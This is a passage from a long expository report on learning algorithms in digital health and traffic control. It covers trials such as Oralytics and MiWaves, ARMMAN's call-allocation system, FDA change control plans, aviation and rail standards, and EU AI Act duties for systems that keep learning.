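The checks missed other problems. An engineering fault caused the system to save data from seven of the 79 participants incorrectly, making the data unusable. The larger problem was the timing of the prompts. The app relied throughout on the usual brushing times that participants had given when they enrolled. Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, examined 1,808 half-days in which a participant both got a prompt and brushed. In 47.6% of them, the participant had brushed before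 the prompt arrived.

Those late prompts could not have improved the brushing they were meant for. The software was following its specification, so a check for departures from it could not detect the problem. The late prompts also affected what the algorithm could learn. If a timely prompt adds ten seconds of brushing and nearly half of prompts arrive too late to add any, the average recorded benefit will be about five seconds. A check on whether prompts arrived before brushing would have been simple to add, but someone had to think of it first, just as someone has to think of a hazard before a safety analysis can include it.

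### What Oralytics found

The trial's registry entry, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, lists its main question as whether sending a prompt improves brushing. Trella and colleagues left that question to a later analysis, which does not appear to have been published by December 2026. Researchers can still answer the question because the algorithm randomised every decision with a known probability. However, they cannot tell whether the algorithm did better than a fixed schedule, because the trial used the algorithm for every participant.

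Trella and colleagues tested whether what the algorithm had learned was real. They considered 16 situations, which differed in time of day, recent brushing, recent prompts and app use. For each, they re-ran the trial 500 times in a simulation where prompts had no effect in that situation, and compared the estimated benefit of prompts with the estimate from the actual trial. The comparison supported the algorithm's finding that prompts help in the evening after a week of poor brushing and few prompts, if the person had not opened the app the day before. It also supported the finding that prompts don't help in the morning if the person already brushes well, has had several prompts and is using the app. In a third situation, the estimated benefit had climbed steadily during the trial, but the simulations produced similar climbs by chance. Without this test, the team might have carried a false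 finding into the next version of the algorithm.

In the second Oralytics trial, which was under way in 2026, the software decides by coin toss whether to send a prompt and learns only the timing. It predicts when each participant will next brush and schedules the prompt before that time, leaving a larger gap when the prediction is less certain. Among the first 20 people to finish, 58.8% of the scheduled times fell within the three hours before brushing, compared with 48.8% of the times participants had stated themselves. Only 19.1% of the scheduled times fell within the hour before brushing, compared with 26.0% of the stated times, though with so few people this difference may be due to chance.

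The comparison also favours the learned times because half of them came with a prompt, which may have caused people to brush soon afterwards, while the stated times came with none. Gullapalli and colleagues could check this by counting only the half-days on which the coin toss resulted in no prompt.

### Three other learning programmes

MiWaves, which aims to reduce cannabis use among people aged 18 to 25, ran from March to May 2024 with 122 participants, each for 30 days. Twice a day, an algorithm chose whether to send a message with advice, and it updated itself daily. The reward was based on engagement with the app, not cannabis use, so it could rise even if nobody used less cannabis. All participants had the algorithm, so the trial could not show whether it worked better than a simpler system.

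Its team had more time than the Oralytics team and automated the check for too many messages, which found no excess in either trial. Other faults occurred. On the first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants without the learning software registering the change, and the software gave one person the decision meant for another. The server also ran short of memory twice, and the software crashed. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes a further bug that made the algorithm use the wrong time of day. The team corrected it during the trial and gave the new version its own number, so analysts can tell which version made each decision.

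Ghosh and colleagues argue that researchers should otherwise leave an algorithm alone once a trial has begun. The algorithm is part of the treatment under test, and if staff keep adjusting it, nobody can say what the trial tested. Teams therefore have reason to plan fallbacks in advance, so that they can deal with a fault without inventing a new rule on the spot.

A team can easily lose the record of what its algorithm did, as happened in HeartSteps, a programme that encourages walking. Five times a day, the algorithm decided whether to suggest activity, based partly on recent step counts. When the counts arrived late, the software used estimates but did not log them, and the real counts later overwrote them. The researchers therefore could not reconstruct some of the decisions, and so lost one of the main advantages of deliberate randomisation for those decisions.

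The REINFORCE trial, reported by Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues in 2024, measured how reliably 60 people with diabetes and poorly controlled blood sugar took their medicine. All of them had electronic pill bottles that recorded each opening. For half of them, an algorithm chose the content of text messages and learned from the pill-bottle records. Adherence in this group was 13.6 percentage points higher than in the control group (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1). The control group got no messages, so the result supports sending messages but cannot show that choosing them with a learning algorithm is better than sending a fixed set of good messages.

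### Why messages came first

All four programmes send messages, and the faults in MiWaves show why that is a sensible place to start. When one person was given another's decision, the worst result was an unhelpful message or none, but the same fault in insulin dosing could have killed someone. People also respond to messages within hours, and the system makes dozens of decisions for each person, whereas a cancer trial may wait months for one outcome per patient. Pawel and Held note that adaptive randomisation is often impractical when outcomes take that long.

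Low risk also makes consent simpler, but it does not determine who benefits. Oralytics was meant for disadvantaged people, yet participants needed a smartphone with a data plan, home Wi-Fi, fluent English and at least 16 teeth. The trial also excluded people whose living situation was too erratic for regular data collection. These conditions made the system workable and ensured that participants could consent. However, they also meant that the shared model learned nothing from people without a stable home, who may brush at less regular times and need more help.

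### Choosing which mothers to call

The Indian charity ARMMAN sends mothers automated voice messages about pregnancy and infant care, and many stop listening. Health workers call some mothers to encourage them to continue, but these calls are scarce, unlike phone notifications, so ARMMAN's SAHELI system chooses who gets one.

SAHELI treats the problem as a *restless bandit*. In an ordinary bandit, an action the learner does not choose stays as it was. Here each mother is an action, and she may start or stop listening whether or not anybody calls her. Working out the best plan for thousands of mothers together is infeasible, so the system gives each one a separate score, the Whittle index. Imagine that the programme earned a payment $m$ for every week in which it left a mother alone. Her index is the smallest payment at which not calling her is as good as calling her:

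$$W(s)=\min\{m: Q_m(s,\text{no call})\ge Q_m(s,\text{call})\}$$

Here $s$ is her current state, listening or not, and $Q_m$ is the expected future total of weeks listened plus payments. A high index means that a call would make a large difference. Each week the system lists the mothers with the highest indices.

Suppose there is one call to make, and only next week counts.

| Mother | Chance she listens without a call | Chance with a call | Gain |
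|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 82% | 2 points |
| B | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| C | 5% | 8% | 3 points |

The system calls B because a call to her produces the most listening. C listens least and probably knows least about the care her baby needs, but the system will not call her in any week when there are enough mothers like B to fill the list.

Mate and colleagues tested this approach in a field trial published in 2022, with 23,003 mothers over seven weeks. One group got calls chosen by the index, another got calls in rotation, and a third got only the usual service. Calls chosen by the index reduced the fall in listening by about 30% compared with the usual service, and also did better than calls in rotation. The comparison with rotation matters most because it separates the benefit of choosing well whom to call from the benefit of making calls. The trial did not measure the health of mothers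 or babies.

Unlike Oralytics, the system in that trial did not learn from its own decisions. It estimated each mother's chances from earlier records and kept those estimates fixed, updating only whether she was currently listening. No mother therefore got a call merely as an experiment. But if the model wrongly predicted that C would not respond, the lack of exploration harmed her, because the programme never called her and so never discovered the error.

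The programme could reserve some calls for mothers picked at random. If it made 1,000 calls a week to a population of 20,000 and reserved 50 for this, it would soon learn whether mothers like C respond better than predicted. That would do little for C herself, who would have about a 10% chance of getting one of those calls over 40 weeks. To protect her, the programme would have to guarantee a minimum share of calls to the groups the index tends to leave out, and accept that some of those calls will achieve less than a call to B.

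## How medical regulators treat systems that learn

In the United States, a company that wants to sell software for setting drug doses usually needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which treats such software as a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a brief for members of Congress, says that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. This approach suits a frozen policy but not an online learner, because the version that treats the next patient may differ from the one the FDA reviewed.

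### When software counts as a device

Software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, unless Congress has excluded it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes, among other things, software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. An app that encourages walking could be excluded, depending on what its maker claims. Oralytics is harder to classify, since its prompts are meant to prevent dental disease. The classification may not matter in practice, because the FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules for some low-risk software.

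The Act also excludes some software that advises health professionals. The FDA gives its reading of this exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document that the consultancy Innolitics has transcribed as *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). To escape regulation as a device, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors or laboratory instruments.
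2. It works with medical information of the kind that clinicians discuss, such as a diagnosis or a single test result, or with sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's decision without directing it. A ranked list of treatments meets this condition, but an instruction to give one particular treatment normally does not.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely mainly on the software. The FDA considers this impossible for urgent decisions, because the professional is unlikely to have time.

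Several of the FDA's own examples concern drugs and fluids.

| What the software does | Device? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests several intravenous fluids, based on a hospital patient's daily blood tests | No, if doctors can review the basis | It offers options from separate test results |
| Flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug | No, if doctors can review the basis | It draws attention to a known risk |
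| Judges the risk of digoxin poisoning and recommends the antidote | Yes | It gives a specific, urgent directive |
| Warns staff that a patient may have sepsis | Yes | It gives a specific, urgent alarm |
| Calculates a mealtime insulin dose for a person with diabetes | Yes | The user is a patient and the decision is urgent |

The AI Clinician would almost certainly count as a device because it recommends one of 25 dose combinations to doctors who may have little time to check the recommendation. Its inputs are also a problem. It summarises a patient's measurements every four hours, and the FDA accepts a single blood-pressure reading as medical information but treats hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings as a pattern. Showing doctors a ranked list of doses could satisfy the third condition, but the decision would still be urgent.

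Under its 2026 guidance, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements when software gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This change is little help with learned dosing policies, which are most useful where doctors disagree about the right dose.

Critics wanted larger changes. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that opponents of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the FDA had added conditions with no clear basis in the statute. The statute's fourth condition does not mention urgency. The FDA infers that urgency matters from automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated advice, which the agency says grows when they are rushed. This inference is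 reasonable, since doctors in the simulated-ward experiment let some unsafe doses through even without time pressure. The public could not comment on the revision before its release, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size.

### Predetermined change control plans

Device makers normally need a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and getting one takes too long for a policy that updates every week. For AI devices authorised in the second quarter of 2026, the FDA took a median of 170.5 days to authorise standard submissions and 29 days for a faster type, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026).

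In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A maker can now submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can carry out the planned changes without another submission. The law covers all types of device. FDA staff stressed in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), that such plans are optional.

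The FDA's guidance on plans for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and its August 2025 reissue recommend the same three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often it will happen, and whether it will be the same on every device.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It includes pass marks set in advance.
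- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

According to the 2024 text, the maker should promise not to release a change that fails its tests, unless the cause is found to be unrelated to the plan and the change passes a retest. Changes must stay within the device's intended use. The FDA prefers a few specific changes to a general permission to improve the model. A maker that departs from its plan may be selling an illegal device, which the FDA can seek to seize.

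In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, which resembles a dosing policy, software recommends ventilator settings and a clinician enters them. The maker plans to retrain the software at individual sites for patients with a particular condition. If the retrained model meets the plan's limits on outcomes and adverse events, the maker can release it at those sites. But if the maker has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan, it needs a new authorisation.

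The plan must also state whether each change is manual or automatic. A change is manual if a person acts, reviews or decides at some step. It is automatic if software installs the update by itself, which the FDA also calls continuous learning. The distinction does not depend on where the data come from. If an engineer had approved each of Oralytics's Sunday updates, the changes would have been manual, even though the algorithm was learning from its own decisions.

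The FDA says it will consider plans with automatic changes but that they are more complex. It suggests that makers set "boundaries or guardrails" on the range of automatic updates and discuss them with the agency before submitting a plan. It does not specify how narrow the range has to be.

### A plan for an online dosing bandit

Suppose several hospitals use a contextual bandit to choose among five doses of a drug. The software knows each patient's age, weight and kidney function, and learns from a blood test two days later. It picks a dose at random 5% of the time and updates itself every week. Its plan might look like this:

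| Part of the plan | What it would specify |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Only the numerical weights in the dose-response model can change. The five doses, the inputs, the patient group, the reward and the exploration rate stay fixed. Updates are weekly, automatic and the same at every hospital. |
| Protocol: data | How the software handles missing blood tests, records the probability of each dose, and reserves some patients' records for testing |
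| Protocol: retraining | The minimum number of new patients before an update, and the largest permitted change in any patient's recommended dose |
| Protocol: testing | Limits on overdoses and underdoses, both overall and for people with poor kidney function |
| Protocol: release | How the software informs doctors of an update, monitors harm and returns to an earlier version |
| Impact assessment | The risks from exploration, corrupted data and a long series of small changes |

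The testing section would be the hardest to write. The FDA expects makers to test each version on data kept separate from the training data. The maker of an image classifier can run every new version on the same labelled scans. Treatment records, however, show only what happened after the dose each patient received.

If the random 5% is spread evenly over five doses, each dose other than the preferred one has a 1% chance. If an update then changes the recommendation for 10% of patients, it affects about 100 people in a test set of 1,000, and only about one of them will have received the newly recommended dose. The records therefore contain almost no direct evidence about the update. Exploring five times as often would raise the number to about five people, but five times as many patients would get a random dose.

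Assessing rare harms takes even more data. Showing that the serious-injury rate is below 1 in 1,000 would require 3,000 patients, and at 200 patients a week, the next update would replace each version before it had treated that many. Updating twice a year would give each version about 5,200 patients, but the evidence would arrive only after those patients had been exposed to the risk.

The maker could instead show that everything within the guardrails is safe. If each patient gets one dose, the injury rate under any policy $\pi$ satisfies

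$$\sum_x p(x)\sum_{a\in A(x)}\pi(a\mid x)\,h(x,a)\ \le\ \max_{x,\;a\in A(x)}h(x,a)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the share of patients of type $x$, $A(x)$ is the set of doses the guardrails allow them, and $h(x,a)$ is their injury rate on dose $a$. If every permitted dose is safe enough for every type of patient, the bandit cannot exceed the limit, whatever it learns. Each dose's average injury rate across all patients would not be enough, because the policy could learn to give a dose mainly to the people it harms.

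With five doses and two levels of kidney function, this approach would need about 30,000 patients. The result would also hold only while the risks stayed the same. Removing the riskiest doses before release would make the evidence easier to collect, but the bandit would have less to learn.

Small losses can also add up. If each version could be half a percentage point worse than the one before, ten updates could lower the success rate by five points. To address this, the FDA asks makers in its guidance to compare each new version with both the original and the one just before it. But every weekly test is another chance for a harmful update to pass by luck.

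The plan would also need a rule for removing bad records, because restoring an earlier version of the software would not remove them. If corrupted blood-test results caused a bad update, restoring last week's weights would help only until the software retrained on the same results.

Choosing between shared and local learning creates a similar difficulty. The FDA wants a device's labelling to describe the version in use, including any changes specific to one site. If 100 hospitals each updated their own policy weekly, they would produce 5,200 versions a year. A shared policy would produce only 52, but one hospital's faulty data could then change doses at all the others.

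Exploration fits the guidance least well. Planned changes are supposed to maintain or improve safety or effectiveness. Retraining may do so, but the random doses used for exploration are not meant to help the patients who receive them. The guidance does not discuss this, though its checklist covers whether data collection complies with the rules on human research. The FDA could reasonably treat the random doses as an experiment that requires patients' consent.

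### Has the FDA authorised an adaptive AI device?

In November 2024 Jessica Paulsen, an FDA digital health official, told an advisory committee that the agency had not authorised any adaptive AI-enabled devices, Healthcare Dive reported. By then the FDA had authorised change control plans for other AI devices.

Yesil Science's blog post *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (August 2026) appeared to report an exception. It concerns Contour ProtégéAI+ 2.0, GE HealthCare's software for outlining tumours and organs on scans before radiotherapy. According to the post, the company can now deploy model updates automatically without new submissions.

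Only the second half of that claim has support. The FDA's clearance letter confirms that the agency reviewed and cleared a change control plan for the product. GE HealthCare (2026) describes the plan as a framework for introducing future models and does not claim that the software learns from the patients it is used on. The first half of the post's claim seems to come from mistaking an update that needs no new submission for one that needs no human involvement.

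According to the 510k Database, which copies FDA records, the clearance dates from 27 March 2026, so it was not new in August either. The FDA's entry for the previous version, cleared in February 2025, lists no change control plan.

Wider records show no adaptive device, so Paulsen's statement may still be true, but they cannot confirm it. Innolitics found that 12 of the 86 AI devices authorised in the second quarter of 2026 referred to a change control plan. At least 11 of the 12 produce images, measurements or diagnostic assessments, not doses. In the same quarter, the FDA cleared Bayesian Health's sepsis-flagging system without such a plan. The Congressional Research Service counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices and mentions none that learns in use. The FDA's database entries show whether a device has an authorised plan but not whether its changes are automatic.

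### Insulin controllers as a precedent

Automated insulin systems are the nearest authorised precedent, because they change doses without a doctor approving each one. When the FDA authorised Control-IQ in December 2019, it created a device class for software that adjusts insulin automatically and works with compatible pumps and sensors. Every later device in the class must meet conditions called special controls, listed in section 862.1356 of the federal device regulations.

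Makers have to provide clinical data that represent the intended users and show that people can operate the device safely. They must also trace each hazard to a tested safeguard. The device has to keep treatment safe if it loses contact with the pump or sensor, and record important events. The FDA can require makers to collect more data after release to look for rare harms.

Some devices in this class adapt to the person using them. The iLet, which the FDA cleared in May 2023, starts with the user's body weight and then adjusts its dosing according to their glucose readings. The Bionic Pancreas Research Group tested it in a 13-week randomised trial, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022. Average HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the device and stayed at 7.7% with standard care.

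The iLet does not necessarily contradict Paulsen's statement. Engineers designed its adaptation rule, which does not change in use. A bandit's learning rule is also fixed, so the two differ partly in degree. The iLet adjusts a controller built around how insulin affects glucose, and one user's data do not alter another user's doses. A single update to the shared bandit could change treatment for thousands of people.

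A bandit could use the safer design if it learned separately for each patient within fixed dose limits. This works for insulin because a sensor sends a new reading every few minutes. A drug that takes two days to show its effect would give the bandit only a few results to learn from during a hospital stay.

### Learning during a clinical trial

A company can also let a policy learn during a trial, then freeze it before selling it. Under the FDA's 2019 guidance on adaptive trials of drugs and biological products, researchers can change a trial based on interim results if they plan the changes before it begins. These changes can include response-adaptive randomisation. Researchers must also limit the chance of a false conclusion and keep interim results from influencing how staff run the trial. Separate FDA guidance from 2016 covers device studies.

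The International Council for Harmonisation, which writes common guidance for drug regulators, released a draft standard on adaptive trials, E20, in June 2025. It covers changes in how a trial allocates participants, as well as early stopping and changes in sample size. The FDA invited comments on the draft that September, so the final text may differ.

E20 covers trials meant to confirm whether a treatment works, not software that keeps learning after sale. It also leaves a gap for a company that wants to sell a learned policy. If the policy changed every week during a year-long trial, only about one participant in 50 would receive a dose from the final version. The company would still need to freeze that version and test it before selling it.

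### The UK's AI Airlock

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency runs the AI Airlock, a programme for working with companies on problems that existing rules handle poorly. Its pilot, which began in 2024, included a service from the company Newton's Tree that monitors AI tools in hospitals for loss of accuracy, for example after a hospital buys new equipment or starts to treat different patients. The project is useful preparation for regulating online learning, but showing that a model can safely update itself is much harder than monitoring its accuracy.

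### The dispute over monitoring after release

US rules on device changes do not cover this kind of deterioration. If a frozen dosing policy becomes unsafe because the patients have changed, the maker has not modified the device, so nothing triggers a new submission.

The Congressional Research Service describes a disagreement over whether the FDA needs new powers. Some argue that device law is poorly suited to AI, and others want new ways to monitor performance after release. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FDA identify the legal changes it needs to oversee AI devices. Congress later gave the FDA 90 days from the passage of its 2026 budget to report on its powers to monitor performance and patient safety after release.

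Opponents of new legislation say that existing law is flexible enough. In the brief, they cite the FDA's ability to exempt some moderate-risk devices from review before release, but such exemptions reduce oversight. A better example is section 515C, which lets the FDA attach performance and notification requirements to a change control plan. Another is section 522 of the same Act, which lets it order makers of certain higher-risk devices to carry out studies after release, normally for up to three years. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) also notes that the final guidance on change control plans asks for post-market surveillance, where the draft asked only for real-world monitoring, which suggests a more formal approach.

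These powers are probably sufficient for a new online dosing system, because the FDA can refuse to authorise it without adequate monitoring. The case for new authority is stronger for frozen devices already on the market. Change control plans are optional, so requirements attached to them do not apply to a device without one. The FDA can order studies of some of these devices, but a three-year study may end before a hospital's patients or treatments change.

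Makers must also report adverse events, but individual reports are a poor way to detect bad dosing. A patient who dies of sepsis after receiving too little fluid may look much like one who dies despite good care. Detecting a rise of two percentage points in mortality would take more than 10,000 patients, as would detecting an equal fall in a trial of the AI Clinician. Analysts would still have to rule out other causes, such as sicker patients.

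There is also no settled way to measure performance. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public for methods of evaluating AI devices in real use, with comments due that December. In August 2026 it sought views on monitoring devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). New legal powers would achieve little without agreement on what hospitals must record and which results require action. For the dosing bandit, hospitals would have to record every dose, the probability with which the software chose it and the patient's outcome. The FDA and the maker would also have to agree in advance on the injury rate at which the software would stop learning and return to its original version.

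## Rules for traffic control and the EU AI Act

In the United States, software that times traffic lights or sets variable speed limits does not need approval from a federal agency, unlike software that sets drug doses. The state, county or city that runs the road decides whether to use it. Federal law mainly limits what the software may show to the public.

### Federal sign and signal rules

The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) publishes the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices, the national standard for signs, signals and road markings. Its 11th edition took effect on 18 January 2024, and states had two years to adopt it or an equivalent of their own. A state that disregards the manual can lose federal highway funding, and injured people can cite departures from it when they sue.

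Some of its rules limit what a learned policy can do with a signal. A yellow light should last 3 to 6 seconds, and its length must not vary from one cycle to the next within the same timing plan, so a policy cannot shorten one yellow to clear a queue sooner. The walk signal should normally last at least 7 seconds. People who step off the kerb as it ends should have time to cross at 3.5 feet per second, which takes about 17 seconds on a 60-foot road. An action mask or a conventional signal controller can enforce all these rules.

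The manual does not cover how software chooses among permitted displays. An authority needs FHWA's permission to experiment with a non-standard sign or signal, but not to run a policy that shows ordinary reds and greens, even if the policy explores at random. The manual also sets no maximum wait for pedestrians, so a policy could follow every rule in it and still make them wait too long.

An agency that spends federal highway money on traffic-control technology must also carry out a systems engineering analysis under Part 940 of the federal highway regulations. It has to define its requirements, compare alternatives, identify standards and test procedures, and plan how to run the system. The rule dates from 2001 and has no test specific to learned policies.

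The rest depends on the contract. A city can demand simulation results, shadow running and an acceptance test, as Tennessee did for its speed-limit software, but another city can buy a similar system without them. This leaves the decision to the people who know the road and are accountable for it, but a small town may have no engineer who can evaluate a neural network.

Crash reporting is also weaker for traffic signals than for automated vehicles. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. It amended the order in 2025, but the order does not cover traffic signals. If a signal with a learned controller contributes to a crash, the police report may not mention the software.

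### Aviation and rail

Aviation software that affects safety needs a regulator's approval. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), covers software that assists a person (Level 1) or works with one as a team (Level 2). It applies to models frozen at the time of approval and excludes reinforcement learning and any model that keeps learning in operation.

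In November 2025 EASA opened a three-month consultation on its first proposed AI rules, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025). The proposal covers supervised learning and unsupervised learning, in which a program finds patterns in unlabelled data. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reports that EASA will extend the framework to reinforcement learning later. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, give aerodromes as one example.

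EASA has therefore deferred reinforcement learning without banning it. One likely reason is that its framework, like the original AMLAS, relies heavily on requirements for training data, and a policy trained in a simulator does not have such data in the same form.

Aviation has already accepted a related kind of policy in ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots when to climb or descend. Its developers set penalties for collisions and unnecessary alerts, and a computer used a probabilistic model of how aircraft move to work out the best advice for each situation. The result is a fixed table, which engineers could test extensively before standards bodies adopted the system in 2018. ACAS X shows that a policy can pass aviation's checks even if nobody wrote its rules by hand, although it did not learn by trial and error.

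Rail signalling standards are stricter about software that changes. The European standard EN 50128 ranked safety software by integrity level, from 1 to 4. At all four levels, it listed using AI to correct faults and letting software reconfigure itself while running as "not recommended". Developers who used either technique had to justify it. EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 in 2023 but did not establish a route for certifying learned components at these levels.

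Railways can still use learned software outside the interlocking, the system that prevents conflicting train movements. A learned program could propose which of two trains should go first, and the interlocking would block any unsafe route, much as the conventional controller did in the simulation of the Manchester junction.

| Setting | Policy trained by reinforcement learning, then frozen | Policy that learns in use |
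|---|---|---|
| US roads | Allowed if the displays follow the federal manual | Allowed on the same terms |
| European aviation | Deferred to a later extension of EASA's framework | Outside EASA's guidance |
| European rail signalling | No established route for safety functions, but possible for scheduling | "Not recommended" for safety functions if the software reconfigures itself |

### When a traffic signal is high-risk in the EU

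The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on *providers*, who develop AI systems or have them developed, and *deployers*, who use them. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two ways for a system to become high-risk. The first is to be a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, or a safety component of such a product. The second is to have a use listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes safety components in the management and operation of road traffic.

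In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software used only for efficiency or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

A signal controller trained to shorten queues may or may not count as a safety component. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as a safety component. They exclude a platform that analyses traffic flow but does not directly change how the road is managed. Under the guidelines, assessors should also consider whether a backup system could prevent harm.

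A conventional controller and a conflict monitor already prevent conflicting greens, but they do not prevent harm from permitted actions, such as when a queue backs up onto a motorway. A provider that cites these safeguards to argue that its policy cannot endanger anyone would therefore have a good argument only about collisions between streams of traffic that both have a green light. The draft guidelines mention gridlock and delayed ambulances as consequences of a malfunctioning traffic-control system. But the Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, before the new definition became law, so the final guidelines may differ on this point.

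The Commission adds that a traffic system is high-risk only if a member state has designated its operator as a critical entity under a separate directive on essential services. That directive gave governments until 17 July 2026 to identify these operators. It excludes public bodies for which traffic management is not an essential part of their general activity, which could exempt many city councils.

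The same software could therefore be high-risk on a national road network and exempt in a town, even though a pedestrian faces the same danger in both. Providers may not know which rules apply, because a critical entity does not have to disclose its status to them. The European Commission suggests that providers can choose to meet the high-risk requirements anyway, or that buyers can write them into contracts.

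### Medical devices, aircraft and trains under the Act

Under the AI Act's product route, AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device needs assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that member states authorise to check products. Software that recommends drug doses normally needs this assessment. The notified body checks it against both the AI Act and device law in one procedure.

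The amended Act also lists types of AI for which notified bodies must show competence. One type, as worded in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is "AI systems that learn from their environment". This should help stop an assessor who knows only image classifiers from approving a dosing bandit. Notified bodies that already assess devices have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act.

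In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, so that the Act would apply to them less directly (LexisNexis, *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden*, 2025). The Digital Omnibus moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A.

Section B already covers aviation and rail. Most of the Act's requirements do not apply directly to Section B products. Lawmakers will instead build equivalent requirements into each sector's own rules, which is one purpose of EASA's proposal. Member states may also allow these products to be tested in real conditions, under a plan agreed with the authorities.

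### Duties for systems that keep learning

Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems that learn after release to reduce the risk of "biased outputs influencing input for future operations (feedback loops)". A traffic signal can create such a loop if its policy gives a side street too little green time. If 10% of the street's drivers switch to other routes each month, traffic there falls from 200 vehicles an hour to about 56 after a year. The detectors then record little demand, which appears to justify the short green.

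More data from the same detectors would not reveal the mistake, so the provider could compare demand with counts from before the policy was in use. It could also guarantee each street a minimum share of green time.

Article 14 requires that people can oversee a high-risk system, override its output and make it "come to a halt in a safe state". As on Interstate 24, operators could not review every decision, so effective oversight would require alarms for unusual waits or queues. Operators would also need a way to switch any junction to a fixed timing plan, because turning the signals off would not be a safe state at a busy junction.

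After a "substantial modification", a provider normally needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment "shall not constitute a substantial modification". The FDA's predetermined change control plans are similar, but the FDA reviews those plans, whereas the provider of a road-traffic system carries out the conformity assessment itself, without a notified body. The provider can therefore write its own plan for updates and decide that the plan is adequate, although authorities can examine the documents later.

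### Application dates

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus entered into force six days earlier and postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Systems | Original date | Date in force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, including road traffic | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
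| Regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

None of the high-risk duties described above therefore applies to traffic or medical systems yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

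If a system is in use before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 regardless. The law does not settle whether retraining counts as a design change. Retraining with the same reward, inputs and network arguably leaves the design unchanged, but a new reward is arguably a design change. This grace period could therefore discourage a city from correcting a badly chosen reward before 2030, because the correction would make the rules apply sooner.

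### A signal controller that retrains every month

Suppose a city uses one learned policy at 100 junctions. On the first of each month, the software retrains on the previous three months of data and installs the new version. A conventional controller enforces minimum green and clearance times. The table compares duties in the United States and the EU, assuming that the system is high-risk under EU law and that the new rules already apply.

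| Task | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Document | A systems engineering analysis if the project uses federal highway money, plus whatever the contract requires | Risks, data, design, test results, instructions for operators and the planned monthly changes |
| Test | Compliance with the federal manual, and the city's own acceptance test | Tests against measures and thresholds set in advance |
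| Approve | The city | The provider assesses its own system, then registers it with national authorities |
| Keep records | As the contract or state law requires | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months |
| Report harm | No federal duty to report a software fault | Serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |

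For the monthly updates to count as planned, the EU provider would have to describe them precisely. It might allow only the network's weights to change, and keep the reward, inputs and junctions fixed. It could also limit how much any street's share of green time may change, both in one month and in total since the original version. Adding priority for buses would fall outside this plan and could require a new assessment. If the city made such a change without the provider, the city could become the legal provider and take over the original provider's duties.

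Monthly crash counts could not show whether an update was safe. If the 100 junctions together have 200 injury crashes a year, about 17 will happen while each version is in use. If a version raised the rate by 30%, there would be about 22, but about one month in eight would have 22 or more by chance, even with no change in the rate. The city would need measures that respond faster, such as red-light running, the longest pedestrian waits and queues that block the previous junction. It would also need to test each version in simulation and shadow running before release. A US city could adopt the same tests voluntarily.

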